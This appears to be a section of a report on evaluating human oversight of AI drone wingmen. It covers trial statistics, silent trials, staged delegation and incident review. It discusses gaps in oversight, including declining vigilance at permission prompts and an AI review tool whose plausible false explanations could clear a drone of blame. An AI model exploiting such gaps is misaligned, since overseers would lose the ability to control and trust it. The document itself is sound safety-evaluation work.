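Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to measure control directly. They had 21 people without medical training play the doctor in charge of a hospital during a pandemic. In each round, participants assigned 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or treatment at home, with only three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. They first worked alone, then with an AI in three ways, in random order: it advised them, it took the patients they passed to it,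 or it handled every patient after receiving their instructions.

The researchers measured three things:

- whether people felt in control, from questionnaires;
- whether the decisions followed the ethical guidelines, as judged by a medical expert;
- whether the decisions matched each participant's own values, such as whether age should count.

People felt about equally in control in all the arrangements, but decisions followed the guidelines most often when the human and the AI divided the patients, and next most often when the AI only gave advice. When the AI handled every patient, compliance was not significantly better than when people worked alone. Asking leads whether they feel in control is therefore a poor substitute for checking the decisions.

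The comparison with personal values failed as a measure. Scores were close to zero in every arrangement, possibly because participants had no strong views on these questions or because the short patient descriptions didn't prompt them to apply their values. The study also provides little evidence about urgent decisions, because participants reported feeling little time pressure.

### How many trials are enough

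Trials with people are slow, and it takes a great many trials to show that a failure is rare. If a wingman misses a necessary escalation with probability p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.001, this falls to 5 per cent after 2,995 trials. About 3,000 trials without a miss therefore support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a clean run that long would happen at most one time in 20. Any misses make the requirement longer:

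| Misses seen | Trials needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |

Only decisions that needed the lead count as trials. The test at the start of this section had 100 of these in 1,000 decisions, so 3,000 trials would take 30,000 decisions.

Stricter limits need far more evidence. To support LeClair and colleagues' limit of one dangerous activation in 100,000 hours of cruise, a system would have to fly about 300,000 hours without a dangerous activation. If the 500 drones the US Air Force plans to have each flew 200 hours a year, the fleet would take three years to reach that total. By the same arithmetic, even if the 61.3 hours of flight tests had included no dangerous activations, they would have supported only a rate below about one in 20 hours.

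LeClair and colleagues doubt that flight tests or simulator tests alone can establish the failure rates of such complex systems, and they also call for large numbers of randomised computer simulations. These can supply millions of encounters, but they cannot show how a system handles anything the model omits, such as parachutists.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose 30 leads make 100 decisions each, with no misses. Decisions by the same person tend to resemble one another, so they contain less information than 3,000 decisions by different people. A standard correction divides the total by

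1 + (decisions per person − 1) × correlation

With a modest correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so the 3,000 decisions are equivalent to only about 500 independent ones. That is enough to support a claim that the miss rate is below roughly 1 in 170.

Even 3,000 independent trials can miss a rare combination of events. If a jammed radio and an urgent request coincide once in 10,000 decisions, there is a 74 per cent chance that the trials include no such case.

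Software updates weaken the evidence further. A clean record with last month's version applies to this month's only if the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged. Engineers may be able to show this for a timer or a fixed rule, but showing it is much harder if they have replaced the language model inside an agent, because even models of the same family can differ in how readily they ask for help.

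The leads' performance can also change over time. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. A trial with fresh leads may therefore overstate how well the same people will do after six months. Experience could also make them better at spotting a bad proposal, so the trial has to run long enough to measure whether they improve or get worse.

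### From silent trials to full use

Before giving a wingman any authority, an organisation can run it silently alongside people, as Project Bluebird plans to do in its shadow trial. The wingman records when it would have asked and what it would have done. Replaying recorded flights, as Hook and colleagues did, applies the same idea at lower cost.

A silent trial can show missed and needless escalations in ordinary work. It can't measure late answers, because nobody receives a request. It also can't show how the wingman's choices would have turned out, because events follow from what the people did.

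Real operations still provide data that a laboratory can't easily supply. AINonline's *Reliable Completes Detect and Avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026) describes flights by a company whose system uses ACAS Xu to warn remote pilots of other aircraft and advise them on manoeuvres. A company vice-president called the data "nearly impossible to generate in a lab environment". The company has an interest in its own tests, but the results from Van Nuys support the general point.

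After a silent trial, the organisation can release the wingman in stages:

| Stage | What testers can measure |
|---|---|
| Approval mode | How quickly and accurately leads answer |
| Veto mode, for actions that are easy to undo | How often leads catch a mistake in time |
| Full delegation within fixed limits, for decisions too fast for any lead | How the wingman's own decisions turn out |

Before the organisation moves to veto mode, testers can use a simulator to check whether leads still catch deliberately wrong proposals. The organisation should also decide before each stage which results would make it go back a stage, because people who have come to rely on the wingman may be tempted to explain those results away.

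After an incident, investigators need to reconstruct what the wingman detected, when it asked, what the lead saw and when the answer took effect. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is developing an AI tool called ARCADE for this kind of review. It takes in flight data and pre-mission information so that pilots can question it as they would a human pilot. The laboratory has delivered a prototype to the Air Force unit that experiments with drone wingmen.

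ARCADE could save a lot of time in a debriefing with dozens of questions. But its programme lead acknowledges that it shares public language models' problems with false statements and bias. An investigator would need to check its explanations against the raw data, especially when they are plausible and would clear the drone of blame.

Reviewing only accidents would leave out most of the evidence. IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) recommends that airlines check, for every resolution advisory, whether the crew filed a report, whether they responded quickly and strongly enough, and whether anyone reviewed the flight data. An organisation could check its wingmen's requests in much the same way. It should first define a good response, because the share of responses that EUROCONTROL classed as "opposite" fell from 34 to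 1 per cent when the test changed.

Monitoring has already improved TCAS. Problems that appeared in service with version 7.0 led to version 7.1, which replaced the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". Pilots no longer have to work out the manoeuvre from the display.

Each update needs a new round of tests, because an update can reduce the total number of failures and still introduce new ones. If the old software fails in 100 simulated encounters and the new software in 80, 30 of those 80 may be encounters that the old version handled safely, and leads who learned to trust it there will be unprepared. Lee and colleagues developed a form of stress testing to find such cases. It runs two systems side by side in the same simulated conditions and rewards the search algorithm for finding failures that only one of them has.

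Past accidents make useful tests too. LeClair and colleagues recreated real crashes in their flight trials, and the system avoided the terrain. Engineers could add every serious escalation failure to a permanent set of tests, though a wingman that passes them all may only have become good at avoiding those failures.

### What no method yet establishes for tactical wingmen

Nobody can yet calculate a convincing risk ratio for a drone wingman's tactical escalation rule. The encounter model that Londner and Moss used came from radar data on ordinary flights across US airspace, but no comparable public record of fighter pilots leading drones appears to exist. An opponent who worked out when the drone would wait for an answer could also deliberately create those situations, so their past frequency would be a poor predictor of their future frequency.

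Testers would also struggle to agree on what counts as a failure. Anyone with the data can check whether two aircraft came within 500 feet, but experienced pilots may disagree about whether a drone should have asked before following an intruder. The number of missed escalations will then depend on who is judging. Using several judges could at least show how much they disagree, as it did with the instructors who graded Project Bluebird's agents.

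There is little evidence about the leads, either. In the Air Force's F-22 flights, each pilot directed only one drone, and the STAR-SKY study measured how participants handled their own aircraft. No published trial appears to have measured how quickly and accurately a pilot answers competing requests from several wingmen while flying a fighter.

With existing methods, engineers can prove that a drone discards expired approvals, measure in a simulator how many answers arrive within six seconds, and use a silent trial to count how often the drone would interrupt its pilot on patrol. Those results would not show whether a drone that asks its pilot about tactics does better in combat than one that decides for itself.
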